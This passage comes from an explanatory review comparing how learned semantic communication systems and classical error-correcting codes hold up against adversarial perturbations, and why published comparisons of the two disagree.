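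Training against attacks on the embeddings also protected the encoder's output, and did so better than training against attacks on the output itself. Training against output attacks made the system much more vulnerable to attacks on the embeddings, but training against both largely avoided this weakness. When the channel also faded, the gains and losses were smaller.

The same approach failed when the receiver had to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. Three of the four retrained systems gave practically the same answer for every sentence, even without an attack. The fourth, trained on attacks after compression, still worked, but attacks on the embeddings reduced its accuracy more than they reduced the undefended system's. On one dataset, the difference between the two reductions was about 31 percentage points.

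All these changes require software inside the transmitter, so the experiment is more useful for understanding training than radio attacks. It shows that a semantic system can be robust at one point and fragile at another, so a single score for the whole system can be misleading.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The most important difference between the two comparisons is how the researchers attacked the classical code. Sadeghi and Larsson used a perturbation made for another system, and the code held up well. Zhang, Shao and colleagues designed an attack for the code itself, which broke it at low power. These findings are compatible. A classical code may look robust mainly because few people have tested it against anything but noise.

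The attackers also had different information. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation works without knowledge of the message or exact timing. The attack on the LDPC code uses the received signal to pick out bits that noise has already made doubtful, but an attacker transmitting from a distance would not know the noise in the receiver. A fixed perturbation chosen without knowing the bits strengthens about as many of them as it weakens, so an LDPC code might do much better against it than in these results.

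Semantic systems would also be harder to attack under such conditions. *DeepGuard* (2025) notes that most studies of attacks on DeepJSCC are simulations, and that an attacker can hardly choose the right power without knowing how strong the legitimate signal is at the receiver.

The learned systems also fail in different ways. The receiver in an autoencoder link chooses one of 16 messages, so a small perturbation that moves the signal across a decision boundary makes the whole block wrong. A DeepJSCC decoder produces an image, which can be slightly wrong. In this respect, the autoencoder is more like the LDPC code than like DeepJSCC, even though it is made of neural networks. Part of the disagreement may therefore arise because some systems fail abruptly and others degrade gradually.

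The classical baselines also differ greatly. A four-bit Hamming code is so small that its weakest points are easy to calculate, and its receiver finds the most likely codeword exactly. An LDPC decoder handles much longer blocks but only approximates the most likely codeword, and an attacker can exploit cases where the approximation is poor. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the learned and classical systems the same task and attack each with perturbations designed for it, both fixed and tailored. They would also have to test several levels of damage and use random noise as a control.
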